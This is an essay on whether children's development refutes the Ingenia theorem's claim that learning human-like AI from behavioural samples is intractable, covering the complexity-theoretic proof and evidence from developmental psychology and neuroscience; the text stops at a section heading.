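# Whether Human Development Solves the Learning Problem That Hardness Proofs Describe

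## What does the proof say is hard, and why do children seem to refute it?

The Ingenia theorem is a result about building human-like artificial intelligence by machine learning. It belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues introduced the theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They named it after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains programs on samples of human behaviour in the hope that one of them will come to behave like a person. They conclude that no learning method, present or future, can produce such a program from such samples in a feasible amount of time.

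The obvious objection to the proof is that children acquire human cognition. Smithsonian Magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* reports that a four-year-old already knows a good deal about plants, animals and machines, and about desires and beliefs. A few years later the same child can argue, plan, tell a joke and work out why a friend has stopped speaking to her. She needs only a brain weighing less than a kilogram and a half, ordinary meals and the company of other people. Almost every child learns these things within a few years, so learning them cannot require more time than the universe has. Acquiring human cognition must therefore be feasible, and a proof that it is infeasible must either contain a mistake or concern something other than what children do.

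Judging this objection takes some precision about what the authors proved, starting with the word "hard".

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the length of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. An exponential algorithm takes something like 2^n steps, so each extra bit of input doubles the work. When n is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n^3 steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years to finish 2^n steps.

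A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and intractable if none does. This is only a rough guide to which problems can be solved in practice, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps is polynomial but too slow to be useful. The distinction also depends on how running time grows with input length, so it applies to problems whose inputs can be any length, not to a single input of fixed length.

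For many problems, nobody can prove that no fast algorithm exists, so theorists compare the problems with one another instead. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some setting of its variables. Checking one setting is quick, but finding one that works may mean searching through 2^n settings for n variables, and no known method is fast on every formula. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that satisfiability is at least as hard as everything else in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is NP-hard. Most theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time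 algorithms, which amounts to believing that P (the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time) is not equal to NP. This remains unproven, and every claim of intractability below depends on it or on a closely related assumption.

NP-hardness is also worst-case hardness, meaning that no efficient method works on every instance of the problem. Individual instances can be trivial. For example, an instance of satisfiability whose formula never uses "not" is true when every variable is true.

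Researchers usually prove that a new problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for the new problem would provide a fast method for an old problem already known to be hard. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* contains an example from cognitive science that goes back to a proof by Otworowska and colleagues. The old problem, Dominating Set, is to decide whether one can pick k nodes in a network so that every other node has a link to at least one of them. The new problem, Toolbox Adaptation, is to assemble a set of mental shortcuts (a toolbox) that serves well enough across the situations of an environment. The proof gives a fast way to translate any network into an environment. Anyone who could assemble toolboxes quickly could therefore solve Dominating Set quickly by translating the network, assembling the toolbox and reading off the answer. Since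 Dominating Set has no fast method unless P equals NP, neither does Toolbox Adaptation.

### AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr. Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. They represent a situation s as a string of n bits and a behaviour b as a string of m bits. For each situation there is a set B_s of behaviours that people might display in it, and this set is always smaller than the set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia draws samples, each a pair (s, b), from a target distribution D of human behaviour in different situations.

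The formal problem is then as follows. Given an integer K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A which, with probability at least δ(n) over the luck of the sampling, satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where the situation s comes from D.

The integer K represents the amount of memory Dr. Ingenia has available to store the finished program. If she buys more, she faces the same problem with a larger K. The authors think engineers who expect machine learning to deliver a human-level system are assuming, at least implicitly, that their approach keeps working as K grows.

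The right-hand side of the inequality is the pass mark, which is the success rate of blind guessing, |B_s|/|B|, plus a margin ε(n). With behaviours of nine bits there are 512 possible behaviours, and if four of them suit a given situation, a random pick is human-like 4 times in 512, or about 0.8% of the time. The margin can be tiny as long as it is "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed power d it stays at or above 1/n^d once n is large enough. The same is true of δ(n), the chance that the learning works at all. For example, with n = 1,000 and both functions set to 1/n^2, Dr. Ingenia meets the standard if one training run in a million gives her a program that beats guessing by one part in a million.

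She may express her programs in any language that can describe at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. The authors think it would be scientifically better to assume a language that can express any computation, but the proof does not need this. They also allow every candidate algorithm to run in polynomial time, so a human-like program may be hard to find even if it runs quickly.

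They grant Dr. Ingenia five further advantages over real engineers:

- (a) She can sample human behaviour at random and without bias, as often as she has time for.
- (b) Her data contain no noise, no errors and no irrelevant material. Real training data come mostly from the internet, stripped of context, and nobody knows exactly which situation led to which behaviour.
- (c) She may use any method at all, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
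- (d) She needs only a slightly better than negligible chance of ending up with a program that is slightly better than guessing.
- (e) A program that meets this low standard is guaranteed to exist.

The guarantee in (e) follows from computationalism, the thesis that cognition is a form of computation, which the authors also grant. If cognition is computation, the people whose behaviour Dr. Ingenia is sampling already use some algorithm that produces the behaviour in D. The authors make such generous assumptions because they want a lower bound. If the task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, the messier task that real engineers face must be at least as hard.

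### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The paper reduces from an older problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, because it was already known to be hard. The paper describes this problem as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition.

Imagine a device that emits strings x of n bits, each with a label y that is either 0 or 1. Along with the device comes an integer k and a promise that the device is of one of two kinds:

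- **Perfect.** Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label every time: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
- **Chance.** Every program of size at most k, however slow, does essentially no better than a coin: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

The δ in the exponent is a fixed constant between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the δ(n) of AI-by-Learning. The task is to decide which kind of device one has. This is provably intractable under the usual kind of assumption, even though the two possibilities are so far apart.

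Suppose now that Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that solved AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. She could use it on the device like this:

1. Set K equal to k, and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so guessing scores 1/2.
2. Run the learner on samples from the device. It outputs a program A of length at most k.
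3. Draw fresh samples, run A on each string and count how often the output matches the label. The samples have to be fresh because a program can score well on old data by storing them.
4. Repeat the training and the testing a large but polynomial number of times, since a single run of the learner may succeed only with the small probability δ(n).
5. Keep the program with the best score. If it beats 1/2 by a non-negligible amount, answer "Perfect". If not, answer "Chance".

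With a Perfect device, a short program that predicts the labels exists, so each run of the learner has at least a δ(n) chance of producing a program that does better than guessing. After enough runs, the learner has almost certainly produced a good program, and the tests pick it out. With a Chance device, no program of length at most k beats guessing by an amount the tests could detect. The learner may output any program within that length, because its guarantee covers only cases where a passing program exists. If it fails to stop, a time limit can stop it. Only a fluke could produce the wrong answer, and more samples make flukes rarer.

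The learner is fast by supposition, the programs it outputs run fast, and the number of repetitions is polynomial. So the whole procedure is fast and solves Perfect-vs-Chance with high probability. No fast procedure can do that, and hence no fast learner for AI-by-Learning exists. The argument needs a learner that copes with whatever samplable distribution the device embodies, "regardless of the distribution D" in the words of the proof's appendix, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes. (A distribution is samplable if some polynomial-time procedure can draw examples from it.)

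### What Hirahara proved

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, a paper in pure complexity theory that is not about minds. It settled a question Ko raised in the early 1990s, whether learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. Ko had shown that no "relativizing" proof could establish that it is. A relativizing proof still works unchanged if every program can consult an arbitrary outside source of answers, and the vast majority of proofs in the field are of this kind. The related question of whether finding the smallest circuit for a given function is NP-complete is even older. Levin reportedly delayed publishing his founding work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include a proof that it is.

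Hirahara's theorem takes as input a size limit s and a circuit that generates a distribution of labelled strings. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where an efficient program of size s predicts every label from the case where no program of size s·n^ε, even with unlimited running time, does better than 1/2 plus the tiny amount in the definition above. (This ε is different from the earlier one and shrinks slowly as n grows.) The second case covers programs somewhat longer than s, whereas Perfect-vs-Chance uses the same limit k in both cases. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore need a slightly weaker result than Hirahara proved, so the hardness carries over.

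This result matters for AI-by-Learning partly because its Chance case is so close to a coin toss. Most earlier results on the NP-hardness of learning left a constant gap, so a short program might still have been right, say, 51% of the time in the Chance case. With that gap, Dr. Ingenia's tests could not have distinguished a weak success from a failure, and the pass mark would have had to be much higher. How generous idealisation (d) can be therefore depends on how strong Hirahara's bound is.

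The other feature is the size limit. In these instances, it is easy to find some rule that fits all the labels. The rule adds up certain bits of x and checks whether the sum is odd or even, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds which bits to add. Hirahara proved that it is hard to decide whether such a rule can be written as a short program. Such a rule never needs much more than n bits to write down, one for each position in the string, so the question is trivial unless the limit is tighter than that. If a learner may output any polynomial-time program, whatever its length, NP-hardness is still an open question, and the evidence that learning is hard rests on other assumptions, such as those that underlie cryptography.

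Hirahara's reduction uses random choices, and so does the procedure that turns a learner into a solver of Perfect-vs-Chance. A fast learner would therefore give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm with a small chance of error. The Ingenia theorem assumes that not every problem in NP has such an algorithm, which is formally a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Few theorists would see much difference in practice, because most expect that randomness never makes an intractable problem tractable.

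### An example with numbers

If n is 10,000, a situation is 10,000 bits long, which is about 1,250 characters of plain text, or some two hundred words. If the learner's programs beat a coin flip by 1/n^2, or 10^-8, they are right 50.000001% of the time. In the Chance case, if the constant δ is 1/2, then n^(1−δ) is 100, and no short program beats a coin flip by more than 2^-100, or roughly 8 × 10^-31.

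Detecting an advantage of 10^-8 takes around 10^16 fresh samples. The share of heads in N tosses of a fair coin typically differs from one half by about 1/√N, give or take a factor of two. An advantage is detectable only when it is larger than this random variation, so N has to be around one divided by the square of the advantage. A computer that carried out a billion tests a second would need nearly four months to examine a single program. If the learner succeeded in only one run out of 10,000, the procedure would have to examine tens of thousands of programs, which would take several thousand years. The procedure still counts as polynomial time, because 10^16 is n^4, but it was designed for a proof and is impractical to run.

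Noticing an advantage of 2^-100 would take about 2^200 samples, or 10^60. The proof turns on the contrast between these two rates of growth:

| n | Advantage 1/n^2 | Samples to notice it | Advantage 1/2^√n | Samples to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-4 | 10^8 | 10^-3 | 10^6 |
| 256 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 10,000 | 10^-8 | 10^16 | 8 × 10^-31 | 10^60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-12 | 10^24 | 10^-301 | 10^602 |

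At n = 100 the "negligible" advantage is the larger of the two. They are equal at n = 256, and beyond that the "negligible" one is always smaller. Terms like "negligible" and "intractable" describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they can mislead at small sizes.

The low pass mark also contributes to the huge sample counts. A program that was right 60% of the time, where guessing scores 50%, could be distinguished from guessing after about a hundred samples.

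### What the authors conclude about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. Van Rooij qualified this claim when presenting the theorem at a workshop. Learning a model of human cognition from example data is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", according to a summary of the talk in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature.

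They first reject the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close. Anyone who says that a search is bound to succeed in practice, they say, must have a tractable procedure for it, and the theorem rules that out. They also argue that the systems companies already sell cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, because engineers either built them with fast methods or cut short methods that would have taken unfeasibly long. They conclude that these systems deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations and do not capture its distribution even approximately. They call such systems "decoys" and say that if one looks very human-like, it has not been tested severely enough. They expect the same of any system built within the next few decades or so.

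They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because they consider each of these open-ended, as cognition as a whole is. They also think engineers could not get around the result by building a mind in pieces. If modeling the pieces and fitting them together were both tractable, modeling the whole would be tractable too, which would contradict the theorem.

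The authors assume, at least for the sake of argument, that human cognition is computation, which makes it possible in principle to reproduce a mind in a computer. They hold that their proof shows this to be infeasible in practice. They still want cognitive scientists to use computational ideas as tools for building theories, but they reject "makeism", their name for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it and, in some versions, also necessary.

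### Childhood as a counterexample

These concessions rule out some easy answers to the objection from childhood. The authors cannot reply that human minds do something no computer could do, because they grant that cognition is computation. They cannot say that the adult mind takes too much computation to run, because they allow that the algorithm behind it could be tractable. Nor can they doubt that a program with human-like behaviour exists, because idealisation (e) guarantees one. If human development is compatible with the theorem, the explanation has to lie in how a child gets from birth to an adult mind.

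Growing up looks much like AI-by-Learning. A child sees and hears people behave in one situation after another, and each episode could count as a pair (s, b). Her brain's capacity limits what she can store, much as K limits Dr. Ingenia. Nearly every child ends up behaving in a human-like way far more often than chance, while the formal problem requires this in only a non-negligible fraction of attempts. Her data are also worse than Dr. Ingenia's, because they are noisy and partial and come from a handful of people who live near her. If this description of growing up is right, the idealisations meant to strengthen the theorem also strengthen the objection, because children would be succeeding every day at a harder version of the task than the one proved intractable.

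Defenders of the theorem can answer that this description is wrong, because children grow their cognition and never approximate a target distribution from samples.

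## What do defenders say children do instead?

Van Rooij and colleagues do not answer this question directly. The body of their paper contains no discussion of child development, and van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later defence of the same position, do not take it up either. The developmental reply, that children grow their cognition instead of approximating a target distribution, is therefore a reconstruction. It joins what the authors say about the scope of their theorem to older ideas about development from other writers. In outline:

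1. The Ingenia theorem concerns the task of finding, from samples of a target distribution D, a program that approximates D.
2. Children do not face that task.
3. A child's success in acquiring human cognition is therefore not a solution to that task, and it does not contradict the theorem.

Premise 1 comes from van Rooij and colleagues' definition of AI-by-Learning. Guerzhoy, who disputes the proof, also describes its claim as one about obtaining human-like AI by learning from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues go further when they write that nobody can automate making minds or explaining them. But growth from embryo to adult creates a mind, and it has done so billions of times without an engineer. Anyone who uses the developmental reply therefore has to read that statement as a remark about engineering.

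Premise 2 is the defender's own addition, and the defender has to support it mainly with claims about what a child receives, where she starts and what counts as success. Claiming that children have a better method than engineers doesn't help, because the theorem allows Dr. Ingenia any method, including methods outside machine learning and whatever a brain does with samples. It also isn't enough to say that children are not trying to imitate a distribution. Complexity theorists define a problem by its inputs and the outputs that count as correct, so a pocket calculator solves addition problems even though it has no intentions.

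### The child and Dr. Ingenia compared

| | Dr. Ingenia | A child |
|---|---|---|
| What she receives | Random, noise-free pairs of situation and behaviour, as many as she has time for | Sights, sounds and contact, in an order that depends on her age and her own actions, plus answers to her questions |
| What she aims at | A program that behaves approximately like D | Nothing so definite: food, comfort, company, finding out how things work |
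| Where she starts | A memory limit K and a method that must cope with any samplable D | A human brain and body, already growing, usually in a human household |
| What counts as success | Human-like behaviour slightly more often than guessing would produce it | Growing into a person, by whatever standards people apply to one another |

The developmental psychologist Linda Smith studies the input children receive by recording it from their perspective, with cameras, audio recorders and motion sensors. AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Linda Smith on young humans and self generated experience* (2024) lists principles she draws from this work, including that the learner controls the input and that the input comes in a constrained order. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the psychologist Caroline Rowland similarly describes babies crawling towards new toys,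 putting things in their mouths, pointing at whatever interests them and adapting their learning to what happens next.

AI-by-Learning has no equivalent of a child pointing at a thing and hearing its name. Dr. Ingenia draws samples, but she cannot pick a situation and ask what a person would do in it. Such questions can make learning much easier. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite-state machine in polynomial time if it can ask about inputs of its choice and have someone correct its guesses. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that the task is intractable from random examples alone, provided that certain cryptographic codes are secure. These results give a defender some reason to say that a child's access to information differs in kind from Dr. Ingenia's, though they do not establish that asking questions would make AI-by-Learning tractable.

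The difference in the amount of information is less useful to defenders. According to the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Laura Schulz told an audience that the data behind GPT-4 are to a child's data what the population of Tokyo is to the number of people in the room. This helps the objector at least as much as the defender, because if the two tasks were the same, succeeding with so much less data would make childhood a better counterexample.

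Many researchers who regard children as learners still deny that they are learning to reproduce behaviour. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), a machine-learning paper that draws on developmental psychology, distinguishes imitating mature intelligent behaviour from the learning process that produces it. It argues that children do more than predict what they will see or imitate what they hear, and that a machine that learned as they do would look for the mechanisms behind its observations. Alison Gopnik, the Berkeley psychologist whom Tyler Cowen interviews in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, has long argued that children learn much as scientists do. If she is right, a toddler who repeatedly drops her spoon from the high chair is collecting evidence about spoons, falling and her father's reactions, and only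 his reactions resemble samples from D.

A defender can grant that children learn a great deal and deny only that they do it by sampling human behaviour and approximating it. Premise 2 requires only this denial, not the stronger claim that children grow instead of learning, and even a psychologist who thinks babies learn like scientists could accept it. It is least convincing for language, where much of the evidence a child needs is other people's behaviour.

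Children also start from a different point than Dr. Ingenia's method does. Van Rooij and colleagues note that any finite set of observations is consistent with infinitely many functions. To generalise beyond the data, a learner therefore needs an inductive bias, something that makes her favour some generalisations over others before she sees any data. Dr. Ingenia may build in any bias she likes, but her method has to work for every samplable distribution, and a bias that helps with one may hurt with another. A child's bias only has to suit the surroundings human children grow up in. Neerlandistiek's summary of van Rooij's talk limits the hardness claim to learning without additional assumptions about the class of models, and one could regard a newborn's brain as a large stock of such assumptions.

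This difference is real, but a defender who relies on it has changed the argument. The defender now attributes the child's success to the right starting point, which a child who learned everything from samples could also have.

### Whatever a child becomes is human

The best argument for premise 2 concerns the standard of success, which for Dr. Ingenia exists before she starts work. Van Rooij and colleagues allow D to come from the cognition of either one person or a finite group. In both cases, each situation already has a set of human-like behaviours, and her program passes or fails against those sets.

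A child has no such function to match. She does not have to become a copy of her mother, and nobody has a description of the adult she is supposed to become. In the earlier example, people display four of the 512 possible behaviours in a given situation. A fifth behaviour from Dr. Ingenia's program would be an error, however sensible it looked, but if a healthy child grows up to produce a fifth, it becomes another thing that people do in that situation.

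Van Rooij and Guest use the tides to show that prediction is not explanation, since people could predict them long before they could explain them. The same example helps to distinguish a child from Dr. Ingenia's program. The program is like a tide table, which is wrong when it disagrees with the sea, because it has to agree with something outside itself. A child is more like another stretch of sea, whose tides don't have to match anything else to be correct.

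The argument works better for cognition as a whole than for particular skills. If a girl in a Dutch-speaking family speaks only a private language at age ten, that language does not count as a variety of normal Dutch, and if she thinks that seven and five make thirteen, she is wrong. Other people set the standards for these skills, and children mostly come to meet them. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to single capacities such as language and reasoning, so a defender cannot ignore these cases.

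The theorem's low standard for success is a further problem for this defence. A grown-up daughter is not a copy of her mother, but she does things her mother might have done far more often than someone choosing at random from all possible behaviours. If D is the mother's behaviour, the daughter easily satisfies the inequality in AI-by-Learning, even if nothing in her development was aimed at satisfying it. A defender can reply that growing up is not a general method for meeting the standard, because it would not work for an arbitrary D. That seems to me the correct reading of the theorem, but the reply no longer argues that children have nothing to match.

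### Easy to run, hard to find

Defenders also hold that human minds run efficiently, which can look inconsistent with a proof that they are out of reach. The tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij defended in a 2008 paper of that name, holds that the problems human minds solve must be ones that a system with limited time and memory can solve. Under this thesis, a psychological theory that has people computing something intractable needs changing.

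Van Rooij argued in that paper that polynomial time is too strict a standard for tractability. She preferred fixed-parameter tractability, which allows running time to grow exponentially, but only with some feature of the input that stays small in practice. For example, someone might need to choose 10 nodes in a network of 1,000 so that every link has a chosen node at one end or the other. There are more than 10^23 sets of ten to try. But at least one of the two ends of any link must be among the ten, so one can start from any link, try each end in turn, and repeat with a link that is still uncovered. After ten choices there are at most 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to check. The search time grows exponentially with the number of nodes to choose, which is small, but only polynomially with the size of the network.

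The thesis is about running a mind, whereas the Ingenia theorem is about finding one from data. The Perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance shows that a program can be efficient to run even when it is hard to find, since an efficient program exists there but no fast method can reliably establish that it does. When van Rooij and colleagues require a theory of cognition to be tractable, they specify that the system under study must be able to carry out the computation, even if scientists cannot.

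A defender can use the thesis to argue for premise 2. Growing up takes a finite brain about two decades, so whatever a child computes along the way must be tractable. AI-by-Learning is intractable, so a child does not grow up by solving it. This follows the authors' general advice for intractable theories, which is to look for a minimal revision that makes them feasible while keeping their motivating ideas. The hypothesis that children become human by approximating D from samples would need such a revision.

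This argument assumes the theorem is true, so it will not persuade anyone who sees childhood as a reason to doubt it. It also shows only that children lack a method that works for every samplable distribution. They might still use samples to approximate the particular behaviour they grow up with.

The argument gives defenders a reason to reject one description of childhood, but it doesn't specify a revised theory, and they have no computational model of development to use instead. Van Rooij and Guest say that no tractable account yet exists of domain-general capacities such as reasoning, communication and concept formation, and the 2024 paper lists learning among the capacities that nobody knows how to realise computationally.

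### Three older accounts of growth

Defenders have to look to older work for a positive account of what children do. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1970s and 1980s that language grows in the mind much as an organ grows in the body. A human embryo does not learn from experience to have arms instead of wings, and he saw no reason to treat grammar very differently. Children hear a limited and haphazard selection of sentences, yet they arrive at similar grammars, which he took as evidence that most of the structure is there from the start. In his account, development is maturation, driven mainly by the organism's own growth programme, while experience starts the process and settles details such as whether the verb comes before its object.

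Jean Piaget gave experience a larger role. *Building Minds*, a set of notes on developmental psychology and AI, summarises his theory as the idea that children actively construct their knowledge rather than passively receive it. An infant begins with a few actions, such as sucking and grasping, applies them to whatever she encounters and alters them when they fail. Piaget thought that later concepts, including number and the permanence of objects, developed from this activity. A five-year-old who watches someone pour water into a taller, thinner glass will often say there is now more water. A few years later she says the amount is the same. In Piaget's view, she reaches this answer by coordinating her own ideas about height and width, not by copying an adult.

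Chomsky and Piaget debated these views at Royaumont, near Paris, in 1975. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who also took part, argued that construction of this kind could not produce new concepts. To learn a concept, he said, a child must form and test a hypothesis about it, which she cannot do unless she can already represent the concept. He concluded that most concepts must be innate. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues against that conclusion.

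It is unclear whether the little initial structure that Piaget's side assumes is enough. In 1991 Gary Drescher described a program that, following Piaget, tried to build concepts from elementary sensations and movements. *Building Minds* counts it as a partial success, but its limits suggest that a child needs more to begin with.

Susan Oyama, whose *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) is a founding text of developmental systems theory, rejected the terms of this dispute. She denied that genes contain a plan of the adult that the environment merely helps carry out. She argued that genes, cells, bodies and surroundings all contribute to development, and that the organism's order comes from their interaction. This is close to self-organisation, in which local interactions produce ordered structure without any component holding a plan or copy of the result.

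On Oyama's view, experience can be decisive in development without being a sample of anything. In many turtle species, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an embryo becomes male or female, but it doesn't give the embryo an example of either sex to imitate. If much of a child's experience works this way, she could depend on it completely without approximating D.

A defender who says that children develop through "maturation and self-organisation" is therefore borrowing from accounts that conflict. Chomsky's account supports premise 2 most directly, because it gives other people's behaviour so small a role in the result. But it relies on evolution to explain the inborn structure, and the NP-hardness of assembling a good toolbox of mental shortcuts suggests that evolution's search may be hard too. In Piaget's account, the child has no target to copy, but she learns from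 the results of her actions, and a critic can fairly call that learning from data. Oyama's account needs no inborn plan, but it also doesn't rank genes above experience in general, so a defender who adopts it has to work out case by case whether the people around a child support development, as the warmth of the nest does, or serve as examples to copy.

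## How much of a child's mind grows without a target to copy?

The developmental reply works only for abilities that depend on the people around a child in the way a turtle's sex depends on the warmth of its nest. The sex varies with the warmth but matches nothing outside the turtle. The reply fails for an ability if the outcome varies with the content of the child's experience so as to match a standard outside her, as when a child raised among Dutch speakers ends up speaking as they do.

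If researchers remove an experience and an ability still develops, that experience cannot have been the model for it. If the ability fails to develop, the experience may have supplied a model or only kept the tissue healthy, as food does. Replacing one experience with another is more informative, because an ability learned by copying a target should change to match the new experience.

### Order from random activity

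Many cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to edges at one angle and hardly at all to others. In *Perceptual Neural Organization*, Linsker (1990) reviews models of how these orientation-selective cells form and notes that macaques have them at birth, before they have seen an edge. One type of model relies on a pattern that already exists in the tissue, such as chemical labels that match each nerve fibre to its destination, but the origin of the labels then has to be explained. In the other type, the pattern self-organises from an initially uniform structure.

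Ralph Linsker, who worked at IBM, built a model of the second type and described it in three papers that share a title. The first is Linsker (1986), *From basic network principles to neural architecture*. It works as follows:

1. The model has several layers of cells. Each cell receives connections from a small patch of the layer before it, and the strengths of these connections are random at first. Cells in the first layer fire at random, independently of one another.
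2. Neighbouring cells in the next layer draw on overlapping patches. Suppose each averages the activity of 100 cells, and two neighbours share 80 of them. Their activity then has a correlation of 0.8, while two cells far apart share no inputs and have a correlation of zero. The noise has acquired a spatial structure, which comes entirely from the wiring.
3. A connection grows stronger when the cells at its two ends tend to be active together, and weaker when they don't. This is a Hebb-type rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It is local, since each change depends only on the two cells concerned.
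4. The layers mature one after another. Under some conditions the rule produces centre-surround cells, which respond to activity in the middle of their patch and are inhibited by activity around it, or the reverse. In a layer of such cells, close neighbours tend to be active together, and cells a moderate distance apart tend to do the opposite.
5. Cells that receive their input from this layer can become orientation-selective.

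The last step follows from short algebra. A cell's output is y = Σ w_j x_j, where x_j is the activity of input j and w_j is the strength of its connection. The main term of the rule changes w_i in proportion to (x_i − mean of x_i)(y − mean of y). Averaged over many rounds of activity, the change is proportional to Σ Q_ij w_j, where Q_ij is the covariance of inputs i and j, which is positive if they rise and fall together and negative if one rises as the other falls. The change in each connection therefore depends on the strengths of all the others.

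Suppose input i has a covariance of 0.5 with a close neighbour and −0.3 with an input further off. If the connections from those two inputs both have a strength of 1, they push w_i up by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the distant one has a strength of −1 instead, they push it up by 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The rule therefore favours arrangements in which close neighbours have the same sign and inputs at a moderate distance have opposite signs. One such arrangement is a band of positive connections with negative ones on either side, and a cell connected this way responds best to a bar or edge lying along the band.

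The rules favour no particular angle, so small random differences in the starting strengths determine which way the band runs. Linsker reported in the second paper that he had specified no orientation at any stage and that the cells emerged without input from the environment. When he added weak sideways connections within the layer, cells with similar preferred angles also formed groups, like the columns physiologists find in real cortex.

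This is growth without a target by the test above, because the cells still become orientation-selective if one stream of random activity replaces another. A given cell may end up tuned to a different angle, but no angle is correct.

The model does need suitable settings. Linsker names two that determine whether centre-surround or orientation-selective cells appear: the size of the patch that feeds each cell, and how closely activity must be correlated before a connection strengthens. He chose these values in the simulation, and evolution would have had to set them in an animal. They specify far less than a plan of the finished layer would, but they are part of the starting state. A suitable version of the rule also performs principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding structure in data, so it can pick up structure from images that contain it. The absence of a target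 here is therefore due as much to the input as to the rule.

### Waves in the retina

Real eyes produce something similar to Linsker's random activity before they can see. In retinal waves, bursts of signals spread across neighbouring cells of the developing retina about once a minute. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, a review of this activity, lists observations of such waves in chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets. Unlike the noise in Linsker's first layer, the waves have a spatial structure, because neighbouring cells fire in sequence as a wave passes. The rest of the visual system therefore receives correlated activity.

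Some types of cell depend more than others on spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction selectivity maps* (2022) reports that the retinas of mice lacking these waves in the first week after birth had almost no selectivity for horizontal motion, although the cells that normally supply it were present and responded to light. Visual experience made little difference. None of the three explanations the researchers tested accounted for the effect of the waves. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) reports that neither the waves nor visual experience contributed to the organisation of orientation selectivity in the mouse retina. Losing the waves does, however, disturb orientation selectivity in the superior colliculus, a part of the brain that receives signals from the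 retina.

A 2026 review, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, describes how molecular cues and spontaneous activity build a first version of the cortical map, which vision later sharpens. It also discusses experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eye into the auditory pathway. Patches of orientation-selective cells like those in visual cortex then formed in the auditory cortex, so the content of the input does shape the result. But before the eyes open, the input comes from the animal's own retina, and the result has no standard outside the animal to match.

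### A mouse brain without neurotransmitter release

Linsker's model and the retinal waves both need cells to influence one another through their activity. In 2000 Matthijs Verhage and colleagues tested how far a brain can develop without this influence. They bred mice without Munc18-1, a protein that nerve cells need to release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. The mice never released any during development, either spontaneously or in response to signals. Their brains still formed the normal layers and fibre pathways, along with synapses that looked normal under the microscope. The nerve cells then began to die, starting in the areas that had formed first.

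Bouwman (2006), in *Studies on the role of synaptic activity in synapse development and gene expression*, counted the synapses in the outermost layer of these animals' cortex, using four embryos per group at each age. The cortex had its usual organisation and number of cells. At 16 days after conception, the mutants' synapses were of normal size, but they had only a third as many as their healthy littermates. Two days later they had a fifth as many, and their synapses had not gained vesicles (the packets that hold neurotransmitter) as the littermates' synapses had. Bouwman concludes that the release of neurotransmitters and related substances is needed to maintain synapses but not to form them. There is some doubt about whether synapses form normally without it, because the mutants already had far fewer at 16 days, the earliest age she examined.

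Later work on other mice supports the general picture. *Assembly of Excitatory Synapses in the Absence of Glutamatergic Neurotransmission* (Sando, Bushong and colleagues, 2017) examined hippocampal neurons that had developed with almost no release of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Some had smaller branches or fewer contacts than usual, but they were largely connected to the right partners. It is less clear why the neurons in Verhage's mice died. His group first blamed the lack of synaptic activity, but the title of a later paper on the same mutation, *Trophic support delays but does not prevent cell-intrinsic degeneration of neurons deficient for munc18-1*, suggests a fault within the cells themselves.

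The mutants help a defender of the developmental reply because their neurons could not pass signals about any experience to one another in the usual way. The layers and pathways therefore cannot be copies of anything the animals encountered. But the animals could not move or breathe and died at birth, and a newborn mouse's brain is less developed than a newborn child's. The experiment shows that a brain's basic layout can form without a target, but it cannot show what a mouse, let alone a child, does with that brain afterwards.

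### Infant stepping

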